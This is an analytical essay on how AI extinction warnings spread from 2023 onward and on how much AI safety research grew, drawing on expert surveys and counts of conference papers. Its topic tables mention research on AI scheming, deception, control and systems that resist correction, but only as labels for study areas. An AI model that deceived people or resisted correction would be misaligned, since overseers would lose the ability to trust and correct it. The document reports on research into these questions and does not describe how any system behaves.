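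By then MIRI was deliberately putting more effort into warnings than into alignment research. This was reasonable if nobody could solve alignment in time, because a halt would give researchers the extra years they needed. But it relied on MIRI's belief that other people's research would fail, not just its own. One commenter who defended the strategy admitted that without this belief they would be much less keen on government intervention.

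Some of MIRI's staff questioned the change. Lisa Thiergart, who managed its research, thought MIRI could contribute more in the medium to long term through research than through public campaigning. She wanted it to develop safety standards and give officials and AI companies stronger technical evidence of the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares held a more pessimistic view than the one behind the strategy. They thought people should find ways to make themselves smarter before trying to align superhuman AI.

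Another commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Late nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they thought carried light, before Einstein showed that they did not need it. Alignment researchers might be stuck for a similar reason, in which case a few people with different ideas could make rapid progress. The comparison shows that a field can be wrong about what is possible, but not that a breakthrough is likely before AGI arrives.

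One reader warned that if alignment seemed to improve over the next few years, whether or not it really had, MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. Others answered that MIRI should say what it believed, and that people would be right to trust it less if alignment turned out to be easier than it had claimed.

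## The extinction warning reaches the public, 2023 and 2024

MIRI decided to put communication first partly because its warnings had recently reached a much larger audience. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Between March and May 2023, two organisations and Yudkowsky each published a short text warning the public about advanced AI. All three received wide coverage, but they described the danger differently and proposed different responses.

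### The pause letter, the TIME article and the one-sentence statement

The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. It asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. The companies and outside experts would use the pause to write safety rules for advanced AI, which independent experts would then enforce. The letter quoted OpenAI's recent statement that it might "at some point" be important to limit the growth of computing power used to train new models, and said that this point had arrived.

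The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter* (2023) listed several dangers, including propaganda, the loss of fulfilling jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and "loss of control of our civilization", but it did not use the word "extinction". It also called for measures that had little to do with superintelligence, such as watermarks on AI-generated media and legal liability for harm. A few days later, the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to ban all AI research or withdraw systems already on the market.

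More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, according to Fortune (2023), and the total eventually passed 31,000. The signatories included Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. No leading AI company paused.

Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wrote in TIME on 29 March that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would most likely die. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He argued that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent such training.

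Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* wrongly reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to threaten countries with nuclear weapons if they continued advanced AI research. But the headline was close to his position, since he had written that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange.

The third text was the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released on 30 May. Its single 22-word sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories that day, including Bengio, Russell, the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted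 that no leaders from Meta had signed.

| Text | Worst outcome named | Request | Who backed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | People lose control of civilisation | A six-month pause and new regulation | Academics, technologists and public figures |
| TIME article | Everyone dies, as the most likely result | An indefinite global halt, enforced by military action if necessary | Yudkowsky alone |
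| One-sentence statement | Extinction, with no probability given | That the risk be a global priority | Academics and the heads of three leading AI companies |

The statement warns of a worse outcome than the pause letter but calls for much less. This helps explain why Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but not the letter. They could agree that extinction was a serious risk without agreeing to stop training their next models. For the same reason, the signatures are poor evidence of support for any particular policy.

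Some people signed both the 2015 and 2023 texts, so comparing the texts is a fair test of whether the field's public tone darkened. Russell and Hassabis signed the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter, which did not mention extinction. In 2023 they signed a one-sentence statement that was mainly about extinction. What these two were willing to say in public had clearly become more alarming.

Their beliefs may have changed less. The Center for AI Safety said in introducing the statement that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many experts shared them. Amodei, for instance, had already joined Karnofsky's conversation with Tallinn about AI risk in 2011. Hinton, however, had changed his mind after seeing what the new language models could do. He told the New York Times in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people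 was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so.

Technical progress on alignment had little to do with any of this, except in Yudkowsky's argument. He wrote that everything had to stop because capabilities were running "vastly, vastly ahead" of alignment. He therefore agreed with the field's critics that the technical work had lagged, but took this as a reason for more alarm.

### The complaint that extinction talk distracts from present harms

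Researchers in AI ethics were among the first to object to the pause letter. Its first supporting reference was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four replied within days that the letter spread fear and hype. They argued that the harm came from companies that exploited workers, took people's data and deployed unreliable systems, and that talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from those responsible. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarking, but wanted regulation to focus on transparency and on holding companies to account.

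*Nature* took a similar position in an editorial that June. Its editors argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which brings AI companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also thought such talk let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion, leaving out people whom AI was already harming. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the same worry among critics of effective altruism, who thought the movement's interest in speculative futures left less attention for discrimination, privacy and workers' rights.

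Both 2023 campaigns also acknowledged present harms. The pause letter mentioned propaganda and job losses, and the press release for the one-sentence statement called it "crucial" to address damage that AI was already doing. But journalists were always likely to put extinction in the headline, so the critics could be right about the effect of the warnings even if they were unfair to the organisers.

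Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of that effect in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose hypotheses after seeing the results. Different groups read news headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival, described immediate harms such as bias, or described its benefits. The participants then rated how much various AI risks worried them.

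Hoes and Gilardi found no evidence that extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms. The headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but their concern about immediate harms, which was already high, did not fall. In every group, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction.

This is good evidence against the claim that people have a fixed amount of worry and that extinction uses it up. It is weaker evidence about the press and politics, where the critics' argument is more plausible. Participants could rate every risk as serious, but an editor has limited space and a legislature has limited time. Even there, coverage of one subject does not have to displace another. If a newspaper goes from ten articles about AI a month to twenty, it can print five about extinction and still print more about discrimination than before. The participants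 also answered soon after reading a few headlines, so the experiments did not test the effect of years of such coverage.

The evidence from government action in late 2023 is mixed. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI that October required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and also covered civil rights, privacy and workers. Britain's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, concentrated on the most advanced systems, as the critics had feared. Research money and effort could also have shifted, and counts of safety and ethics papers are better evidence of that than opinion surveys.

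### Company interests and the meaning of "alignment"

Executives rarely warn that their own products might kill everyone, and many people suspected a commercial motive. This accusation returned in a stronger form in 2026, and *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) distinguishes several versions of it. In one, the warnings are advertising, because a machine that could end humanity must also be very good at commercially valuable work. In another, companies want strict rules that only large firms can afford to follow.

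The second suspicion had some basis. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful AI systems. The next month, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's planned AI law. By asking for rules on future systems while resisting rules on its present ones, OpenAI invited the charge that it preferred whichever regulation burdened it less.

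But the charge does not explain the warnings very well. The Future of Life Institute had asked the companies to stop their most valuable work, and the companies' leaders refused to sign. Yudkowsky wanted to shut the companies down. Most of the scientists who signed the one-sentence statement were academics, and Amodei had been discussing the danger before he had an AI company to promote. A sincere warning might also have been good for business, so finding a company that benefits is not enough to show that the danger is invented.

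Jessica Dai, a doctoral student in computer science, made a more technical criticism in "The Artificiality of Alignment", an essay in *The Gradient* in October 2023. She compared what companies said about extinction with what their alignment researchers did. Much of that work consisted of training chatbots on human judgements about which of two answers was better. This made the chatbots more polite, more useful and less likely to embarrass the company, all qualities customers wanted to pay for. Dai argued that alignment had in practice become a way of building products, and that the companies' need for revenue had shaped the research. She doubted that the research was suited to preventing the catastrophe that supposedly justified it.

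Her argument is about whether the research is relevant to the danger, so it supports the charge that technical work lagged behind the warnings better than a count of papers could. It also does not depend on anyone's motives. Aschenbrenner had made a similar complaint about the same training method earlier that year.

But a method can both make money and reduce risk. A chatbot that follows instructions is easier to sell, and researchers can also use it to study how instructions fail. Companies also paid for research with less obvious commercial value, including Olah's work on interpretability. Dai's criticism fits the most widely used alignment method of 2023 better than the field as a whole.

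### What AI researchers said when asked

People who dismissed the warnings often said that most AI experts did too. Etzioni had argued this in 2016 from a poll about when superintelligence would arrive. A series of surveys that asked researchers directly about the danger provides much better evidence. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, led the surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She and her colleagues survey people who have published at leading AI conferences. They keep most of the questions the same, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) confirms for the first three waves, so readers can see whether opinions have changed.

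In those three waves, Grace and her colleagues asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". From 2022 they also asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The table uses the first question for 2016 to 2023 and the second for 2024.

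| Wave | Respondents | Chance of the worst outcome | Wanted safety research prioritised more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Median 5% | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | Median 5%; 48% gave at least 10% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Median 5%; 38% gave at least 10% | 70% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | Over half gave at least 10% | 72% |

A typical respondent to the 2023 survey thought the worst outcome unlikely but far from negligible, contrary to the claim that experts dismiss the risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. Grace told New Scientist that this general belief in "a non-minuscule risk" mattered more than the exact percentage. The Washington Examiner repeated the remarks in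 *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*.

These answers support the one-sentence statement much better than they support Yudkowsky's article. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction can easily call reducing that risk a global priority, but would have to disagree with Yudkowsky that everyone's death was the most likely result.

The surveys also show that the public alarm of 2023 did not come from a general change of mind among AI researchers. Grace and her colleagues ran the 2022 wave in the summer, before ChatGPT, and the 2023 wave in October, after all three texts. In the 2023 wave, respondents saw an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 wave. But there was no sign that they thought the worst outcome had become more likely. Their median estimate of its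 probability stayed at 5%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell, though the fall may not be real because the 2022 wave covered authors from two conferences and the 2023 wave drew on six publication venues.

AI Impacts published the 2024 wave only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Most of the apparent increase from 38% to its figure of more than half could come from a difference in the question. When Grace and her colleagues asked about extinction or disempowerment in 2023, up to 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the exact wording. Alexander suggests that current numbers would be higher still. The 2024 survey cannot confirm that, though Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping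 frontier development.

### Priority for safety research

The share of surveyed researchers who wanted more safety research rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, before the public campaign began, and has barely changed since. Respondents were comparing the priority society should give this work with the priority it had at the time. Although the field grew between 2022 and 2024, about seven in ten still thought its priority was too low.

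This is some of the best support for the claim that technical work lagged, because it comes from people who mostly did not work on alignment and had no need to defend it. But the survey defined safety research broadly, so a respondent who cared only about reliable medical software could reasonably have answered "more". The definition covered work on long-term existential risks, ways to make systems easier to interpret, formal checks on software, and research on how policy could spread AI's benefits.

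### How much the wording matters

Grace and her colleagues gave different respondents different versions of the extinction question. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or similar disempowerment, and the median answer in 2023 was 5%. Another asked for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. These answers are inconsistent, because extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

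Answers about timing were even less consistent. Respondents in 2023 estimated a 50% chance that machines could do every task better than people by 2047, but their estimate for machines that could do every job did not reach 50% until 2116. Jobs are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, yet they are 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites such framing effects as a well-documented weakness of expert surveys.

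The median also hides very large disagreements. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) points out that answers to the main extinction question in 2023 ran from 0% to 100%. A minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%. A journalist could accurately report either the median or the mean, and readers would get quite different impressions.

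### Who answered

About 21% of the researchers whom Grace and her colleagues contacted replied in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. If people who worried about extinction were more likely to reply, the results would exaggerate expert concern. The results could also understate it, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

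A simple calculation shows how large the first bias would have to be. Suppose half of the respondents give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that such people are *r* times as likely to reply as everyone else. Their true share among all the researchers contacted is then

1 ÷ (1 + *r*).

If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as others, their true share would be 33%. They would have to be nine times as likely to reply for the true share to be 10%. A bias that large seems improbable in a long survey mostly about the pace of AI progress. Grace and colleagues also found that most of the groups they could compare had replied at similar rates. But they could only compare groups using facts that were also available for people who did not reply, and nobody knows how worried those people were.

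Selection can be much stronger among people who choose to attend an event about the danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the same question before the speakers began. Their median answer was about 50%, ten times that of the AI researchers.

New Scientist described Grace as a researcher at MIRI, which is another reason for caution. However, her survey did not show that experts agreed with MIRI. Her typical respondent gave 5%, while the lowest of five estimates from MIRI researchers in 2021 was 66%.

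A survey by University College London asked a different question and seemed to contradict hers. The team asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. Karanam sorted most of the 3,718 answers by hand and reported in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common concern, at 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation. Another 4% named alignment and control, and 1% the loss of human agency. Karanam concluded that the extinction warnings gave a misleading picture of the field's concerns.

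Both surveys can be right, because a researcher may think there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe people out but name criminal misuse as the main worry because they are nearly certain it will happen. Karanam's question is better for finding out what researchers are thinking about, because it didn't suggest an answer. Grace's is better for finding out whether they dismiss the risk of extinction, since researchers may leave that risk out of a short answer without rejecting it.

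## Counting a much larger field, 2024 to 2026

Safety papers became common at the main AI conferences only after the public warnings of 2023. At three of the largest conferences, about nine-tenths of the safety papers accepted between 2019 and 2026 appeared from 2024 onwards. This growth weakens the charge that technical work lagged behind the warnings, at least if the work is measured by the number of papers. But most of the new papers came from people outside the organisations that had issued the warnings, and it is unclear how many address the dangers those organisations described.

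### Eight years of conference papers

The longest recent series comes from the 2026 conference survey, published in July. The survey used a language model to classify all 55,794 main papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conferences, based on their titles and abstracts. The model assigned each paper to safety, to ethics and fairness, to reliability and explanation, or to general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, under safety.

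| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Other papers per safety paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | 299 |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 140 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 150 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 103 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 65 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 23 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 15 |
| 2026 | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 11 |

The 2026 row leaves out NeurIPS, which takes place at the end of the year. The three conferences have similar shares of safety papers, so the 8.3% is comparable with earlier years, but the count of 999 is incomplete.

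Safety's share rose about 25-fold from 2019 to 2026. That figure depends on only nine papers from 2019, and if the model had missed five others from that year, the true rise would be about 16-fold. The increase since 2023 is more than fivefold, and it is more reliable because it starts from 101 papers.

A constant rate of false positives cannot explain the growth. Even if the model was wrong about all nine papers it labeled as safety papers in 2019, its false positives would be only 0.33% of that year's papers. The same rate would produce about 40 false positives in 2026, when the model labeled 999 papers as safety papers. But the error rate may not have stayed constant.

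Silva found almost the same trend at ten conferences, with safety's share rising from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. This is only partial confirmation, because both studies used DeepSeek models and nearly the same definitions and could easily contain the same errors.

By this measure, safety research has grown faster than the rest of machine learning. The three conferences accepted 299 other papers for each safety paper in 2019 and 11 in 2026. The absolute gap still widened, from 2,683 papers to 9,981, but the ratio better shows whether safety research is keeping pace.

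The timing does not show that the warnings caused the growth. Researchers usually write conference papers months before the conference, so 2024 was the first year in which most authors could have started work after both the release of ChatGPT and the public campaigns. The warnings may have persuaded some of them that safety mattered. But ChatGPT and its rivals also gave thousands of researchers a new kind of system to study, and many would probably have looked for its faults without the warnings.

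### What the papers study

The survey's authors gave each safety paper one of 17 topics.

| Topic | What researchers do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what a model computes internally | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as people want | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models resist inputs designed to make them fail | 298 | 13% |
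| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their weaknesses | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | Block dangerous requests and answers | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise AI on work that people struggle to check | 164 | 7% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether models could help cause serious harm | 55 | 2% |
| Monitoring | Watch for bad behaviour while models are in use | 53 | 2% |
| Multi-agent safety | Study what goes wrong when AI systems interact | 45 | 2% |
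| Scheming and deception | Study whether models mislead people | 34 | 1% |
| Agent foundations | Develop mathematical theories of ideal agents | 27 | 1% |
| Six other topics | Policy, strategy, control, model organisms, biological risk and AI welfare | 53 | 2% |

The six smallest topics in the survey included control, with nine papers, and model organisms, with five. Control researchers try to stop an AI system from doing damage even if its goals are bad. Model organisms are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them.

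In a similar breakdown used by Silva, control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk together accounted for 28 of 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%. Silva therefore argued that the catastrophic risks on which the field bases its public case were almost absent from its peer-reviewed research. In this new version of the criticism, the field now produces plenty of technical work, but little of it concerns catastrophe.

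The same four topics account for 101 papers in the conference survey, or 4.3%. Both percentages are low partly because each paper could have only one main topic. Many people study interpretability because they hope to catch deception in future systems, and scalable oversight addresses the problem of supervising AI more capable than people. Adding scalable oversight, monitoring, model organisms and agent foundations raises the survey's figure to 15%, and adding interpretability as well raises it to 43%.

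The share of papers "about catastrophe" could therefore be anywhere from 4% to 43%, depending on which topics a reader accepts. Silva is right that conferences publish little directly about the most alarming scenarios. But a paper on a general method may do more to prevent a catastrophe than one that describes it, so readers cannot determine how relevant the research is from the topic labels.

Counts by topic are less reliable than the totals. According to the conference survey, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, but in Silva's data more than half of the safety papers in 2020 were about understanding models. The difference may arise because Silva did not count attacks on ordinary image classifiers as safety.

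Agent foundations, once MIRI's main programme, has become a tiny part of the published field. In Silva's data, its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, although the number of conference papers on it hardly changed, from about six to about eight. Its share fell because a far larger group of researchers arrived who worked on language models.

Silva was equally critical of how little the new papers addressed present harms. Only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, while about 1% studied people and 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems. None named Black communities. Silva acknowledged that the definitions made part of this result likely, because they put most papers on social bias in the ethics class. The lack of evidence from deployed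 systems is harder to explain by the definitions. It also matters for catastrophic risks, since a model may behave differently in use than in a test.

### Who wrote the new papers

The conference survey also searched each paper's affiliations and acknowledgements for connections to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, then used a language model to check the matches. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers (56%) had such a connection. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the survey could obtain (16%) had one.

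They described this share as "slightly shrinking", which is much too mild. Nine papers are too few to give a precise starting point, but the later years also show a large decline. About 600 of roughly 2,300 papers from all years had a connection. Excluding 2026 leaves about 450 of 1,350, or a third, so the 2026 share was less than half the average for the earlier years. They estimated that they had missed about 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%.

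Between 2019 and 2026, the annual number of papers with a known connection rose by 145, while the number without one rose by 800. People outside the recorded network therefore wrote about 85% of the additional papers.

The safety organisations may still deserve more credit than the remaining 15% suggests. They developed many of the problems and methods that newcomers took up, and a professor who builds on Anthropic's research would not normally list Anthropic as an affiliation or a funder. The conference survey did not analyse citations, which could show how often outsiders relied on the organisations' work.

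Some of the newcomers may also have changed their subject less than the count suggests. Under Silva's rules, a researcher who moved from fooling image classifiers to fooling chatbots would have entered the safety count without becoming any more worried about AI. Such moves would increase research on the weaknesses of language models, but they would be poor evidence that the warnings had persuaded people.

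Authors thanked the funder Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, compared with ten for the Long-Term Future Fund, which is associated with effective altruism, and eight for the Future of Life Institute. Those 120 papers are only about 5% of the total, so most of the published field did not depend directly on Open Philanthropy's grants.

Papers are difficult to attribute to one organisation because authors often collaborate across institutions. In the conference survey, MATS, a fellowship programme for alignment researchers, led the most papers, with 48, followed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46, and Google DeepMind, with 42. The survey counted papers more generously for Mila than for companies. DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

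*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) used a stricter rule for the same three companies. It included a paper only if one of the companies had published it on its website or employed its first author. It found 80 such papers and sorted them into 11 research approaches after consulting experts and existing research agendas.

### Companies and universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* compared safety and reliability papers from five companies and six leading American universities. Of the 1,178 papers, 795 came from the universities and 383 from the companies. Many papers had authors from several places, so the study also divided the credit for each paper among the institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, for example, OpenAI received credit for half a paper. By this count, the universities had 438 papers and the companies 255.

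Safety made up 16% of the companies' generative AI research, compared with 12% of the universities'. This is evidence against the idea that companies publish only on capabilities, though it does not show how they divide their staff or money.

The companies had much more influence than one would expect from their number of papers. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each received far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Citations partly reflect quality, but other researchers also cite a company's papers because they use its models. The totals also depend heavily on which papers the dataset includes. It was missing an OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback that had about 13,000 citations, compared with 17,709 for all of OpenAI's generative AI research in the study.

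The comparison covered five companies and six universities, which is the only reason a third of its papers came from companies. In ETO's worldwide data, the ten most prolific companies account for about 3% of safety articles. Those ten include Robert Bosch, which makes car parts, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. ETO counts all research that makes AI more reliable, which includes a lot of research on cars.

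### Safety overtakes ethics

In 2025 the ten conferences that Silva studied accepted 1,282 papers on safety and 1,213 on ethics. It was the first year in which safety papers outnumbered ethics papers. The gap was much larger at the machine learning and language conferences, which accepted 1,255 papers on safety and 836 on ethics.

When one field overtook the other depends on how they are defined. Silva counted privacy research as ethics, and it made up more than a fifth of the ethics papers. Without it, safety would have been well ahead in 2025. Roytburg and Miller defined safety more broadly and found the two fields almost level over 2020 to 2025 as a whole, with 2,874 papers using only safety terms, 2,959 using only ethics terms and 609 using both.

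Ethics papers in Silva's count increased from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed between 5% and 7% of all accepted papers. Critics of the 2023 warnings had feared that attention to extinction would draw attention away from present harms, but these totals do not show that happening in research. Safety may have displaced some ethics research at the machine learning and language conferences, where ethics fell to 4.2% of papers. Ethics might also have grown faster without competition from safety, but a count of papers cannot show whether it would have.

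AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship among 4,564 people with at least two papers in their collection and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. Their figures imply about 2.8 collaborations within safety and 2.1 within ethics for each one between the fields.

The divide is probably less stark than that sounds. Roytburg and Miller classed more than half of these 4,564 people as mixed, because they had published work containing terms from both fields. The study also emphasised that the fields depend on a few well-connected people, because the top 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 53% when Roytburg and Miller assigned the safety and ethics labels at random. Most research networks have a few people who connect everyone else, so this one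 may not be unusually fragile.

The better evidence is that only 16.9% of pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. This shows a real but moderate separation in who writes papers together, though researchers can read and use each other's work without being co-authors.

### Safety as a share of all AI research

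The conferences are a small, prestigious part of AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* covered English-language articles of all kinds and estimated that about 45,000 of those published between 2018 and 2023 concerned safety. The annual number of safety articles grew by 312% over the period, but they still made up only about 2% of AI research.

Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* had reported an earlier version of the estimate in April 2024. Because ETO's definition is so broad, the headline, if anything, understated the gap between attention and research at the time. Under the conference survey's narrower definition, safety was 1.0% of papers in 2022 and 1.5% in 2023. The headline would be harder to defend for the same conferences in 2026.

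A low average share can also hide rapid change. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that annual AI research grew by 121% between 2017 and 2022, while safety research grew by 315%. Safety's share of each year's output therefore rose by a factor of

4.15 ÷ 2.21 ≈ 1.9.

It nearly doubled before the extinction warnings reached a wide public.

ETO's newest data cover 2019 to 2024. They include 11,829 safety articles with American authors, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. They also include 459,932 AI articles with Chinese authors, 25% of the total, which implies about 1.84 million AI articles. Safety was therefore about 3% of AI research. Some of the apparent rise from 2% may come from rounding or from changes in the data. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions that ETO had improved its records of authors' affiliations and expanded its classification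 of research fields.

ETO's count also grew much more slowly than the conference survey's. In ETO's data, American safety research grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 35% for all American AI research. Over the same years, the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose from 9 to 370. Much of what ETO counts, such as work on explainability, already had a large literature in 2019, while the conference survey counted a kind of research on powerful models that had barely begun.

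### Why the totals differ

Two other recent studies found far fewer papers. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan searched the academic database Scopus for documents with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. Their *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (2025) reports 608 documents from 1995 to June 2025, about a third of them from 2024. The search would miss a paper on deceptive language models that used neither phrase there.

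For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) read a smaller set of papers in full. They searched two databases for AI papers with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", and followed references from 11 influential papers. They found 2,666 results in the databases and 117 through the references, then narrowed these to 383 papers. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled data or corrupted images. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including AI systems that resist correction.

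Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety continues a long tradition of making technology reliable, and that people should not equate it with work on extinction risk. They showed that much safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but their method favoured this result because they searched for the word "robust" and left out forums and most preprints. Their search also ended on 1 November 2023, before about nine-tenths of the papers in the conference survey had appeared.

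| Count | Where it looked | What it counted | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language articles of all kinds | Anything that helps AI work as intended without side effects | 2019–2024 | About 56,000 |
| Roytburg and Miller | 12 conferences, including some workshops | Safety, broadly defined, and ethics | 2020–2025 | 6,442 |
| 2026 conference survey | Main papers at three conferences | Safety of powerful models | 2019–2026 | 2,328 |
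| Silva | Main papers at ten conferences | Safety of powerful models | 2020–2025 | 2,182 |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | Generative AI papers from 11 institutions | Safety and reliability, before and after release | January 2020 – March 2025 | 1,178 |
| Azmi and colleagues | Scopus | Documents containing one of two phrases | 1995 – June 2025 | 608 |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Two databases and selected references | Papers motivated by the need for safe AI | To November 2023 | 383 |
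| *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* | Three companies | Technical safety papers that the companies led or published | To 2024 | 80 |

The largest total is 700 times the smallest. Both could be correct, because most of the difference comes from which sources people searched and how they defined safety.

Two studies can count different amounts of safety research in the same papers if they define safety differently. Silva found 4,317 papers that also appeared in Roytburg and Miller's collection. Roytburg and Miller had classed 1,882 of them as safety. Silva classed only 27% of those 1,882 as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning, and most of the rest as ethics. Silva agreed with 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics classifications. Researchers apparently agree much more about what AI ethics covers than about what AI safety covers.

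### From papers to productivity

Productivity is output per person or per dollar, but it is hard to match the recent paper counts to the staff or funding that produced them. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese's headcount of technical safety staff doubled from 300 to 600 between 2022 and 2025, while the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose from 48 to 744. Papers per person therefore seem to have increased almost eightfold, from 0.16 to 1.24.

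That increase is mostly due to a mismatch in what was counted. The headcount covers organisations that focus on safety or contribute significantly to it, but most of the new papers came from academics outside them. One reader of McAleese's analysis also thought it had missed dozens of organisations.

The headcount supports the charge that warnings outgrew technical work more than the paper counts do. While technical staff doubled, the number of people in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy rose from about 100 to about 500. Many of these people researched governance and issued no warnings, so the increase doesn't measure alarm, but it suggests that the dedicated safety organisations shifted towards persuasion and policy, as MIRI had, while outsiders supplied most of the new technical papers.

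Papers have also become easier to write. A workshop on interpretability received 143 submissions in 2024 and 801 in 2026, and the share with a single author rose from 9% to 24%. The organisers ran the submissions through a detector of AI-written text and found much more of it than in earlier years. They rejected 59 papers before review because the abstract was incomprehensible or the references included serious fabrications. Reviewers were less likely to accept papers with a lot of AI-written text, so such text should inflate counts of accepted papers less than counts of submissions. AI can also help people do good research faster, but a doubling in the number of papers no longer implies that researchers did twice as much work.

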